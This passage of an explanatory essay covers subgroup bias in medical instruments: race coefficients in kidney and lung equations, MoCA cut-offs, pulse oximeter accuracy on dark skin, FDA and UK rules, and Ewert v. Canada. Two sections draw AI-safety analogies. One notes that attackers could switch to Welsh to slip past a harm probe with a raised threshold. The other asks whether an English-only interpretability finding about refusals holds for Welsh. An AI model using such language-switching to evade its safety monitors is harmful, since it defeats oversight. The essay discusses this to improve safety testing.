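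Adding a second marker, cystatin C, supplied some of that information. The equation that combined creatinine and cystatin C without race had about the same gap as the 2009 equation with race, and about 91% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups. Cystatin C alone had the smallest gap but was less precise. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney societies recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt the new creatinine equation, and called for wider use of cystatin C.

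Only 579 of the 4,050 participants were Black, so these estimates are less certain for Black people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, also found that race-specific creatinine equations tended to overestimate filtration rate in Black people, but the size and direction of the error varied between equations and studies.

The coefficient did worse outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues cite poor results in South Africa and Ghana, and two European studies in which it substantially overestimated the kidney function of people of African ancestry. The coefficient was fitted to Black Americans, and it evidently reflects something about those samples that other people classed as Black do not share.

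Even so, the choice of equation matters little when few people in a population are near a cut-off. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. Estimates fell for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, and slightly more of them met the definition of kidney disease, but overall classification hardly changed.

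### Restoring lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant waiting list, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. In January 2023 it began restoring waiting time that Black candidates had lost. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, a hospital has to document that a candidate's estimate was above 20 with the race coefficient and would have been 20 or lower without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

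The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports on a national study of the results. More than 21,000 Black candidates gained time, a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study period. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. The study compared rates before and after the change, during a period when transplants were increasing anyway, so we can't be sure how much of the rise the policy caused.

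Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any waiting-time credit. Some of the others had learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct, and some no longer had the evidence. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 regained waiting time, including one who regained 21 years, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

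An error of interpretation is easier to correct later than an error of measurement. Anyone who kept the original creatinine result can recalculate a kidney function estimate decades later, but no one can recover a patient's true oxygen level from an old oximeter reading.

### What counts as a normal lung

In a spirometry test, a patient blows as hard as possible into a tube. The machine records how much air comes out in the first second and in total, and software compares these volumes with those of healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. For decades, the software usually matched patients by race as well. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published separate equations for predicting these volumes in several racial groups. In 2022, it introduced GLI Global, a single equation for everyone based on the same data.

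*Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the new equation, GLI Global, is a weighted average of the race-specific equations. Calling it "race-neutral" is slightly misleading, because it is neutral only in that nobody has to choose a race before using it.

In a hypothetical case, a Black woman breathes out 2.5 litres in the first second. Healthy Black women of her age and height average 3.0 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile, 3.0 − 1.645 × 0.4, or 2.34 litres, so her result is normal. If the combined reference group averages 3.3 litres with the same standard deviation, the limit rises to 2.64 litres and her result becomes abnormal.

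A Harvard-led team calculated in 2024 that switching to race-neutral equations could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having a breathing impairment, out of the 249 million aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good test. Impairment without blocked airways rose by 141% among Black people and fell by 69% among White people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports the same pattern in hospital records, where the new equation made lung disease appear more severe in 22.8% of Black patients and less severe in 19.3% of White patients.

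The Harvard-led team then checked which equations better predicted symptoms, hospital admissions, new lung disease and death. They used the C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored worse on the lung test than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance. The C statistics for the two sets of equations never differed by more than 0.011.

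Changing the reference group can change millions of diagnoses while accuracy, as measured by the C statistic, stays the same. The C statistic depends on how a test ranks people, and it averages over every possible cut-off. A new reference group moves a whole racial group up or down but largely preserves the order within it. Doctors and employers use one particular cut-off, and many people are close enough to it that the shift can move them across. At the usual 5th-percentile limit, GLI Global detected more true cases among Black participants but also raised more false alarms. Among White and Hispanic participants, it detected fewer true cases and raised fewer false alarms.

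### A cognitive test with one cut-off

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a short test of memory, attention, language and related abilities, scored out of 30. Its developers tested 277 older adults in three groups: people with mild Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment, and healthy controls. They set 26 as the lowest normal score and added one point to the scores of people with little schooling. Comparing diagnosed patients with people known to be healthy risks spectrum bias.

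Later studies tested people from other backgrounds. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test*, an analysis of a South African workplace sample, summarises local research in which the average score of healthy groups was consistently below the threshold of 26. If scores are spread evenly around the average, more than half of healthy people in such a group would fail. Some of these studies found signs of cultural bias that education did not explain, and one suggestion was to lower the threshold to 24.

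*Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* also cites substantial evidence that a cut-off of 26 is too high and that the one-point adjustment for schooling is too small. *Influence of Social and Demographic Factors on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)*, a study of rural Greece, has a table of international research that includes a Korean version with a cut-off between 22 and 23 and an Arabic version whose researchers kept 26. *Screening for Cognitive Impairment and Dementia Among Older People in Custody* describes studies that used the test in prisons, where nobody had validated it. One study's findings suggested that racial differences remained after the adjustment for schooling.

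None of this proves that the test lacks measurement invariance. Less schooling might go with worse cognition in old age, or it might just make the tasks less familiar, and average scores can't distinguish the two. A specialist's diagnosis could serve as the reference standard, but specialists also rely on cognitive tests, which may have the same cultural bias.

One alternative to a universal cut-off is to compare each person with others of similar age and education. *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs* reproduces tables for this purpose, divided by five-year age band and level of education, from a community study of 5,802 people. Muller, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study*, supply similar norms for middle-aged and older Americans, and note that researchers still don't agree on what counts as a normal score. Their participants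 resemble the original validation sample, so the new norms are more precise for similar people but help little with anyone else.

### The argument over corrections

Defenders of race corrections argue that a doctor needs the estimate closest to the truth. The kidney figures partly support them, because among equations that use only creatinine, the 2009 version with the race coefficient had the smallest gap between groups. An estimate that is too low can do harm. Mohottige and colleagues list defenders' concerns about dropping the coefficient, including chemotherapy doses that are too low, less access to the diabetes drug metformin, and exclusion from clinical trials.

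Critics reply that race is a poor substitute for whatever causes the difference. Staff may assign race by eye, people with parents of different races don't fit a yes-or-no coefficient, and the coefficient fails in other countries. Critics also point out that the 2009 equation tended to make Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, and that Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure. An average error of a few millilitres doesn't capture the difference between a delayed transplant and an unnecessary referral.

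Correcting for race can also treat the effects of disadvantage as biologically normal. Suppose polluted air and poor housing have damaged the lungs of many Black people recruited as "healthy" volunteers. Their average lung function will be low, and a patient with the same damage will match it and be told that nothing is wrong. A race-specific equation would still fit these volunteers better than a neutral one, so a better fit doesn't show that the correction is sound. The Harvard-led team raises this possibility and leaves open whether the newly found impairments are hidden disease or false alarms.

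This objection is stronger for lungs than for kidneys. Tracer tests show how well a person's kidneys filter, regardless of the group's average, so researchers can check a kidney equation without deciding who is healthy. A spirometer measures volume just as directly, but the volume that indicates disease depends on the choice of reference group. The MoCA has the same problem. Lower cut-offs for less educated people would prevent many false positives, but they could also miss dementia if poor schooling contributes to it.

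Removing a correction can also do harm, including to the people it was meant to help. The Harvard-led team estimates that GLI Global would disqualify another 754,000 Black adults from firefighting, although most would never apply. It could also raise disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year and cut those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. In another study, surgeons were less likely to recommend an operation for lung cancer when they saw a Black patient's race-neutral results. That might deny some patients a cure and protect others from a dangerous operation.

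Changing a correction by race also affects people outside the corrected group. The CKD-EPI group projected that its 2021 creatinine equation would increase the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease in the United States by about 600,000 and reduce the number of other adults by about 3 million. Some of those 3 million have kidney disease that the new equation does not detect.

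The kidney case suggests that measuring what race was standing in for is better than either keeping or deleting a correction. Cystatin C made the estimate less dependent on muscle and diet, though it did not remove every error. Where no such measurement exists, a developer has to decide which errors are worse and say so openly.

Setting a separate probe threshold for each subgroup is a correction of this kind and needs the same scrutiny. Suppose a probe that detects cyberattack requests gives too many false alarms on Welsh prompts, so the developer raises the threshold for Welsh alone. False alarms fall, but the probe misses more attack requests in Welsh, and attackers who notice can switch to Welsh. The change may be reasonable if harmless Welsh prompts score highly only because the probe was trained on little Welsh. But if the labellers mistook real attack requests in Welsh for harmless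 prompts, the higher threshold will let such requests through, much as a reference group with undiagnosed lung disease makes illness look normal. The developer should therefore have the Welsh labels checked independently and publish the miss and false alarm rates under both thresholds. Retraining the probe on more Welsh might make the separate threshold unnecessary.

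## Rules on subgroup testing and reporting in medicine

Regulators can protect a subgroup by placing four kinds of duty on a manufacturer. A duty to include requires the manufacturer to test the instrument on people from the subgroup. A duty to report requires it to give their results separately. An accuracy limit requires the instrument to work well enough within the subgroup, or almost as well as for everyone else. A duty to warn requires the manufacturer to tell users, usually on the label, that readings may be less reliable for some people.

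Meeting one of these duties doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A manufacturer can include two people with dark skin in a trial but average their results with everyone else's, report a large error in a subgroup but keep selling the device, or print a warning without testing anyone.

Rules also differ in legal force. Most of what the FDA has written about subgroups is guidance, in which "should" means recommended but not required. A manufacturer can choose another method that satisfies the underlying law.

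### Two volunteers out of ten

A new pulse oximeter usually reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended testing each new oximeter on at least ten healthy people of varied age and sex, with at least 200 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. It called for two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, to be "darkly pigmented", but did not define the term or recommend a way to measure skin tone.

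The accuracy limit applied to the pooled readings. A typical A_rms was 3.0% or less for a finger clip and 3.5% or less for an ear clip. Manufacturers were to send the FDA every pair of readings and plot the errors for each volunteer, so its reviewers could check the errors for dark-skinned volunteers. But the FDA did not ask manufacturers to compare groups, and two people would have been too few for a comparison. Parr and colleagues quote the FDA's acknowledgement that it did not recommend making these studies large enough to detect differences between demographic groups.

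The 2013 guidance therefore required tests to include people with dark skin but set no accuracy limit for them. According to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, the international standard for oximeters requires readings from only ten people and has no skin tone requirement at all, though the standards body is revising it.

### Did manufacturers follow the guidance?

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 of these summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. They published the results in *JAMA* in December 2024, and Sleep Review reported them.

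| Period | Summaries | With at least one term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015, around its publication | 87 | 12 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024, after it | 268 | 67 | 25.0% |

Eleven years after the FDA's recommendation, three-quarters of the recent summaries still did not mention skin tone. Those that did often described volunteers only as "dark" or "light", or gave their race.

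A keyword search can't show how many manufacturers tested people with dark skin. Some may have done so without mentioning it in the summary. Others did not need new volunteers, because the FDA lets a company that builds an already cleared oximeter into a larger monitor cite the earlier clearance and check only that the monitor displays the readings correctly. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher than 25%. But a summary that mentions skin colour may still describe a trial with too few dark-skinned volunteers.

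It is also hard to say how much of the increase the guidance caused. The last period includes the pandemic and the Michigan study of December 2020, which gave manufacturers other reasons to mention skin tone. The smaller rise in 2013–2015 is better evidence of an effect, but it is based on 12 summaries.

A device can have FDA clearance and still fail to meet even the pooled limit. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* describes laboratory tests on healthy volunteers whose skin pigment the researchers measured. Only two of the four FDA-cleared devices achieved an A_rms of 3% or less. Four devices are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but the result suggests that regulators need to check some instruments themselves after approval, as well as reading manufacturers' reports.

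### The 2025 draft

In February 2024, the FDA told a public meeting of its advisers that it planned to raise the minimum number of test volunteers from ten to 24 (*Summary Minutes*, 2024). Rachel Brummert, the consumer representative, asked why the number was so low. An FDA statistician replied that 24 would be enough for an oximeter with an A_rms of 2.5% or less. Eleven months later, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft to replace the 2013 guidance, proposed a minimum of 150.

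| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| People with dark skin | Two, or 15% if more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| How testers judge skin tone | Not specified | Colour scale and colorimeter |
| Pooled A_rms | Up to 3.0% or 3.5%, depending on the sensor | Below 3%, including the upper confidence limit |
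| Gap in bias between skin-tone groups | No limit | Below 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

Testers would first match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades. MedTech Dive notes that its designers intended it to be more representative than the Fitzpatrick scale. The three groups are shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Because matching by eye is subjective, testers would also use a colorimeter, which measures the skin's lightness (L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and its yellowness (b\*). These give the individual typology angle, or ITA:

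**ITA = arctan[(L\* − 50) ÷ b\*] × 180 ÷ π**

A lower angle means darker skin. For someone with a b\* of 15, an angle of −50° corresponds to a lightness of about 32. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest group would need an angle of −50° or below. Otherwise, a manufacturer could fill the group with the lightest people who qualified.

Several other recommendations would help keep tests from overstating an oximeter's accuracy. People whose readings helped set the calibration curve could not take part in the accuracy test. At least 30% of the readings would have to come from each of three saturation ranges, including 70% to 80%, where earlier laboratory studies found the largest bias. Manufacturers would have to account for every volunteer and every failed reading, and state what share of each skin-tone group tolerated the lowest oxygen levels. Accounting for failed readings would reveal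 whether a device often fails to get a reading from dark skin, a problem that averaging only successful readings can hide.

### What the new limit would catch

The draft's most important change is its limit on the gap in bias between skin tones. The hypothetical oximeter that passed the pooled limit would fail under the draft, because its three-point gap is twice the limit for saturations above 85%.

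A smaller gap could pass and still affect patients. Suppose an oximeter has no bias on light skin but reads one point too high on average on dark skin, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points in both groups. If a patient's true saturation is 88% and a nurse acts only on readings below 92%, the nurse will miss the problem when the reading is at least four points too high. That happens about once in 44 readings for light-skinned patients and once in 15 for dark-skinned patients. The one-point gap is within the limit, but the miss rate is nearly three times as high for dark-skinned patients.

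The draft also limits only the difference between groups. An oximeter that read two points too high for everyone would show no difference, and could pass the pooled limit if its readings did not scatter much. The comparison would also fail to detect readings that were correct on average in dark-skinned volunteers but more scattered. Reporting a separate miss rate for each group, at the saturations where doctors make decisions, would reveal both problems.

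All 150 volunteers would still be healthy adults. The FDA's reason is that staff can lower a volunteer's oxygen in steps, whereas samples from patients may include few low readings. But oximeter errors are much larger in hospital patients than in volunteers, and weak blood flow is one likely cause. Researchers running an FDA-funded study in San Francisco told the 2024 meeting that oximeters seemed more likely to miss low oxygen when the pulse signal was weak.

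If a manufacturer wants to sell an oximeter for patients with weak blood flow, the draft recommends a bench test with a machine that imitates a weak pulse. In the same document, the FDA notes that such machines cannot reproduce all the relevant features of the body and are not suitable for evaluating accuracy. Adding more volunteers with dark skin would make the validation population more varied in skin tone, but it would still be narrow in blood flow.

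A bigger trial also costs more. In a *JAMA* journal commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could do unintended harm unless the FDA refines it. For example, higher testing costs could raise prices or drive cheap devices off the market.

### Warnings and rewards

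One of the draft's sample label warnings says that differences in skin tone may affect accuracy, particularly when oxygen is very low, and suggests consulting a health care provider. It doesn't say that readings are more likely to be too high in people with dark skin, who need to know this to decide whether to seek help.

The FDA also plans to reward manufacturers with good results. Undark (2025) reports that a manufacturer could label its device as accurate across a range of skin tones, and that the FDA proposes to publish a list of oximeters that have undergone this review. If the manufacturer of a device already on sale submits new data and changes only the label, the agency intends to decide within 30 days. Hospitals could then choose from the list, which might put commercial pressure on manufacturers that a voluntary recommendation alone would not.

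Many oximeters fall outside the rules. The FDA's draft guidance excludes products sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the agency does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A customer worried about a lung infection may not notice the difference between these products and medical oximeters.

### Still a draft in late 2026

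The 2025 document has not replaced the 2013 guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the 2025 document is among the FDA's second-tier aims for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, meaning the agency will publish it if it has the resources. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's running list of device announcements, shows no final version up to 25 November.

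The FDA's device centre has committed to act on 80% of its draft guidance within three years of the close of comments, and on all of it within five. Withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comment also counts as acting. For the oximeter draft, the three- and five-year periods end in March 2028 and March 2030. Figures in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* show that the centre acted within three years on 106 of the 118 drafts issued between fiscal 2016 and 2022.

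Manufacturers have nevertheless begun to advertise performance across skin tones. The FDA cleared a reusable finger sensor from Philips in July 2026, and *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A_rms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Medtronic says its newly cleared Nell-EQ processor is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones and settings.

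A pooled figure of 1.6% is good, but it doesn't show how the sensor performs on dark skin. Suppose a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin and the standard deviation of the errors was 1.3 points in every group. The sensor could be correct on average for everyone else and read 1.9 points too high on average on dark skin, and the A_rms would still be 1.6%. At saturations above 85%, a gap of that size would fail the draft's limit. This example isn't evidence that the Philips sensor has such a gap, but a buyer needs separate figures to rule it out.

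### A binding rule for baby monitors

One type of oximeter already has a mandatory rule on skin tone. Owlet's Dream Sock monitors a healthy baby's pulse and oxygen at home. Because no equivalent device was on the market, the FDA created a new category for it and set requirements for every device in that category. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock*, manufacturers must test the effect of factors such as skin pigmentation and show that their data represent the babies and conditions likely in actual use. The label must state which babies the device is intended for, which babies should not use it, and when it may work less well.

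These conditions require inclusion and warnings but set no accuracy limit for a subgroup, and Owlet's evidence shows how much latitude this gives manufacturers. Researchers can't ethically lower a baby's oxygen, so Owlet tested low saturations by putting the device on the hands of 18 healthy adults. The A_rms was about 2.5%. It was 2.16% in 35 babies at home, but that test compared the device with a Masimo oximeter instead of blood samples, so the readings would still agree if both devices read too high on dark skin.

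Owlet also examined 70 children, covering the full Fitzpatrick scale, and found that signal quality did not deteriorate with skin tone. Signal quality shows whether the sensor can detect a clear pulse, but not whether the device calculates the right oxygen saturation. The evidence therefore met a binding requirement to examine skin pigmentation, but did not establish the device's error in dark-skinned babies.

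### AI-enabled devices and planned changes

The FDA released draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI on the same day as its oximeter draft, as the National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change* reports. The guidance recommends that manufacturers analyse performance by subgroup (such as age, sex and race), clinical site and type of equipment, and explain the results to users. These provisions cover including subgroups, reporting results and warning users, but they set no general numerical limit on the performance gap between subgroups. Such a limit would be difficult to set for devices as different as a heart monitor and a cancer detector.

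The AI draft has higher priority than the oximeter draft. Taylor lists finalising the AI draft among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and 81.6% did not report their ages. As with oximeters, a manufacturer may have information that it did not publish, but a hospital can't use that information to judge whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

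Public clearance summaries may become less common. In September 2026 the FDA published a notice on waiving 510(k) premarket notification for some radiology software that detects disease or moves urgent scans up the queue. Exempt devices do not go through 510(k) clearance, so they have no clearance summary for outside researchers to examine.

If a device changes after approval, tests of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Under the FDA's draft oximeter guidance, a manufacturer would probably need a new clearance after significantly altering the sensor, the algorithm or the data that the algorithm uses. It would probably also need one to extend the device to children under 12, even if the device itself had not changed, because the FDA treats a new intended-use population as a change to the product.

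Repeating this process for every software update would be slow, so in 2022 Congress allowed predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA says it can require the plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

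A plan of this kind protects subgroups only if it tests each one separately. Suppose a company retrains a skin cancer detector and its plan requires overall accuracy to stay above 90%. The new version could be more accurate on light skin, less accurate on dark skin, and still meet that requirement, so the company could release it without asking anyone. A plan with a separate minimum for each skin tone would stop the release if accuracy on dark skin fell below its minimum.

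The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. MedTech Dive reports that finalising broader guidance for all device types was a top priority for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the FDA posted hypothetical examples of plans for novel devices.

### Diversity plans in the United States and a review in Britain

The same 2022 law created diversity action plans. Companies running late-stage drug trials and many device studies would have to give the FDA their goals for enrolling people by race, ethnicity, sex and age, explain those goals, and say how they plan to meet them. They would not have to reach the goals, and the requirement sets no accuracy limit.

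The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in June 2024, then removed it from its website in January 2025 after President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity programmes. The next month, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore deleted pages. (Undark reports that some researchers who study oximeters and skin tone also feared for their funding.) Congress had tied the start of the duty to publication of the final guidance, but the FDA missed the June 2025 deadline for publishing it. A duty written into law can therefore have no effect until an agency completes a later step.

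The British government commissioned an independent review of equity in medical devices, led by the public health researcher Margaret Whitehead. Its report, published in March 2024, covered oximeters and other optical devices, AI tools, and scores that estimate disease risk from a person's genes. The review called for immediate steps, including warnings, to make existing oximeters safer to use on dark skin. It also called for manufacturers to show that new models are accurate in people with darker skin before approval.

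The government accepted the report's conclusions, but they have no legal force of their own. The British regulator does not approve devices directly. According to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, manufacturers are expected to comply with the international standard but don't have to. Since that standard has no requirement on skin tone, a new oximeter can meet it without being tested on any dark-skinned volunteers.

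### Reporting standards for research papers

Medical journals use checklists to make researchers describe their studies fully. Three recent sets of recommendations deal with AI and subgroups.

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, applies to studies of models that predict or diagnose disease. One of its 27 items is to report the model's performance for any key subgroups, with confidence intervals. STARD-AI, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, applies to studies of the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests. It has 18 items that are new or modified from an older checklist, and researchers following it should consider bias between groups. STANDING Together, published in December 2024, is a set of 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. People who assemble a dataset should record who is in it and who is missing, and those who use it to build or test a tool should examine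 how the tool works in groups at risk of harm.

All three mainly require reporting. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly while showing that a model fails badly in one subgroup. That result would be useful, because a hospital serving that subgroup would know not to buy the model. The checklists do not require anyone to recruit a missing subgroup, but an author who follows them must report the gap.

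Researchers often didn't fully follow the earlier version of TRIPOD. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 machine learning studies against it in 2022 and found that a typical paper reported only about 39% of the recommended items. The newer checklists are too recent for this result to be much evidence of how well researchers follow them. Journals can require compliance for publication, but a company that never submits its evaluation to a journal doesn't have to follow any of these checklists.

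### Ewert v. Canada

A Canadian court case concerned an organisation that had relied on instruments for years without checking whether they worked for a group it knew might be different. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences when he challenged the prison service's use of five psychological and statistical tools. One was the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. The others, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99, estimate the risk that a prisoner will commit further violent or sexual offences. The results could affect decisions about security level and release.

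Developers had created and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. A trial judge agreed that the prison service had failed in its duties, but an appeal court reversed the decision because Ewert had not proved that the tools gave false results in his case.

In June 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert on this point, with two of its nine judges dissenting. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate, and the majority held that this duty covers scores from psychological tools. The service had broken the law because it had long known of concerns that the tools might be biased and had not researched whether they were. To keep using them, it would at least have to study whether they worked differently for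 Indigenous prisoners.

The court did not find that the tools were biased, or that they overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. It did not ban them, although it said that the service might have to stop using them for Indigenous prisoners, depending on what the research showed. It set no minimum accuracy for the tools, and it rejected Ewert's claims that using them violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality.

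The important difference between the two higher courts was over who had to produce the evidence. The appeal court wanted the prisoner to prove that the scores were wrong, which would have required a large study that no prisoner could carry out. The Supreme Court required the organisation that used the tools and had the records to investigate. That reasoning depended on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't automatically apply to a hospital or an AI company. It also depended on the organisation knowing about the concern, which could give one without such a statute a reason not to look for problems.

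### Which duties changed practice

The table sorts the rules by what they ask for on behalf of subgroups.

| Rule | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| FDA oximeter guidance, 2013 | Include | Voluntary |
| FDA oximeter draft, 2025 | Include, report to the FDA, limit the gap, warn | Voluntary, not yet final |
| FDA conditions for baby monitors | Test the effect of skin pigmentation, warn | Binding |
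| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | Include, report, warn | Voluntary, not yet final |
| US diversity action plans | Plan to include | In law, but dependent on final guidance |
| UK equity review, 2024 | Include, show accuracy, warn | Recommendations only |
| TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, STANDING Together | Report | Voluntary unless a journal or funder insists |
| *Ewert v. Canada*, 2018 | Investigate accuracy in the subgroup | Binding on the Canadian prison service |

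Judging by the clearance summaries, the voluntary guidance on inclusion had a modest effect at best. Ferryman concluded that the findings show the limits of voluntary guidance alone.

Warnings seem to reach few of the people who need them. In February 2021, the FDA warned the public that skin pigmentation, among other factors, could affect oximeter readings. Three years later, a Mr McClure, who has emphysema, told a meeting of FDA advisers that he had learned of the problem from his daughter. His African American family doctor was the only medical professional he dealt with who seemed to know about it. This is one patient's account, but even a user who knows from the warning that a reading of 93% may be too high still doesn't know the true figure.

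A binding rule had a much clearer effect in kidney care, where more than 21,000 Black candidates regained waiting time after the US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function. The network could enforce the ban because it controls the waiting list. Compliance was also easy to check, because a laboratory either uses the race coefficient or doesn't. The FDA's binding condition for baby monitors is looser, since a manufacturer can meet it with evidence about signal quality.

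Accuracy limits influence what manufacturers measure and publish. The FDA and the international standard both use a pooled A_rms, and Philips reported that number in 2026, even when describing performance across skin tones. If the FDA finalises its limit on the gap between groups, manufacturers will have a reason to calculate that gap and to redesign devices that exceed the limit. No regulator has yet enforced such a limit for oximeters, so its effect on the devices hospitals buy is still a prediction.

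## Whether knowing the mechanism makes representative testing unnecessary

Engineers once expected melanin to cancel out of a pulse oximeter's calculation. Anyone who agreed had little reason to recruit volunteers with dark skin.

A developer could make a similar argument about interpretability evidence. An ordinary test shows what a model did on the test prompts, but not what it will do on others. An interpretability tool can show how the model produced its answer. If the model works the same way on other prompts, the finding should hold for them too, even if no one has tested them.

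### The argument in three premises

Suppose researchers find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks because a certain pattern in its activations, the "harm pattern", triggers the refusal. They have studied only English requests, and the developer wants to rely on the finding for Welsh. The argument has three premises:

1. The researchers have identified the mechanism correctly, so the harm pattern really does trigger the refusals in English.
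2. The same mechanism operates on Welsh requests.
3. Nothing about Welsh requests overrides it.

If all three are true, the model will refuse cyberattack requests in Welsh. But it is hard for the researchers to know that they are true, since everything they have observed comes from English. The oximeter argument failed at the second premise, which held only for light of a single wavelength.

### The case against representative samples

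Many scientists do without representative samples. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) point out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters choose very unrepresentative ones, because nearly identical animals make it easier to see what a treatment does. They then rely on their knowledge of biology to decide where else the result applies.

Rothman and colleagues accept that representativeness may be essential for opinion polls and public health applications. A poll estimates how common an opinion is in a particular population, and a miss rate likewise describes how common misses are in a particular population. By contrast, a single example is enough to show that a model can recognise a cyberattack request in Welsh. The argument from hamsters works best for claims that something can happen, but a safety case usually needs to show that something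 rarely happens.

Critics of representativeness also rightly point out that a sample that mirrors the population contains few cases from small subgroups. If 2% of requests are in Welsh, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, too few to give a useful miss rate. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* summarises the related argument that several unrepresentative samples, such as one for each age group, can reveal an effect that a single pooled sample would hide. Testers therefore need enough cases from every subgroup, but the cases don't have to match the population's proportions, because testers can correct for those afterwards.

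### Correcting for a different mix

The correction uses this formula:

**P\*(y) = sum over z of P(y | z) × P\*(z)**

Here y is an outcome, z is a subgroup, and the star marks the population in which people will rely on the result. P(y | z), the chance of the outcome within each subgroup, comes from the study, while P\*(z) is each subgroup's share of the starred population. If y is a missed request and z is a type of request, the formula gives the overall miss rate.

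*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a formula for adjusting a treatment's measured effect to fit a different population. Its example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the treatment would cure 51% of them all. If only 40% of people in New York are younger, weighting the same cure rates by New York's ages gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%.

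The formula fails if the new population contains a subgroup that the study left out, because the sum then lacks that subgroup's P(y | z). *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) notes that researchers can in principle check for such gaps, but that this is hard when many characteristics matter. Ten yes-or-no attributes, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) states that if the study could never have included some kind of case, researchers must add assumptions or narrow the population they draw conclusions about.

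Reweighting also fails if the outcome within a subgroup differs between the two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by sorting people by language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but age does. If New Yorkers with a given level of skill tend to be older than people in Los Angeles with the same level, they will respond differently, and reweighting by skill will give the wrong answer.

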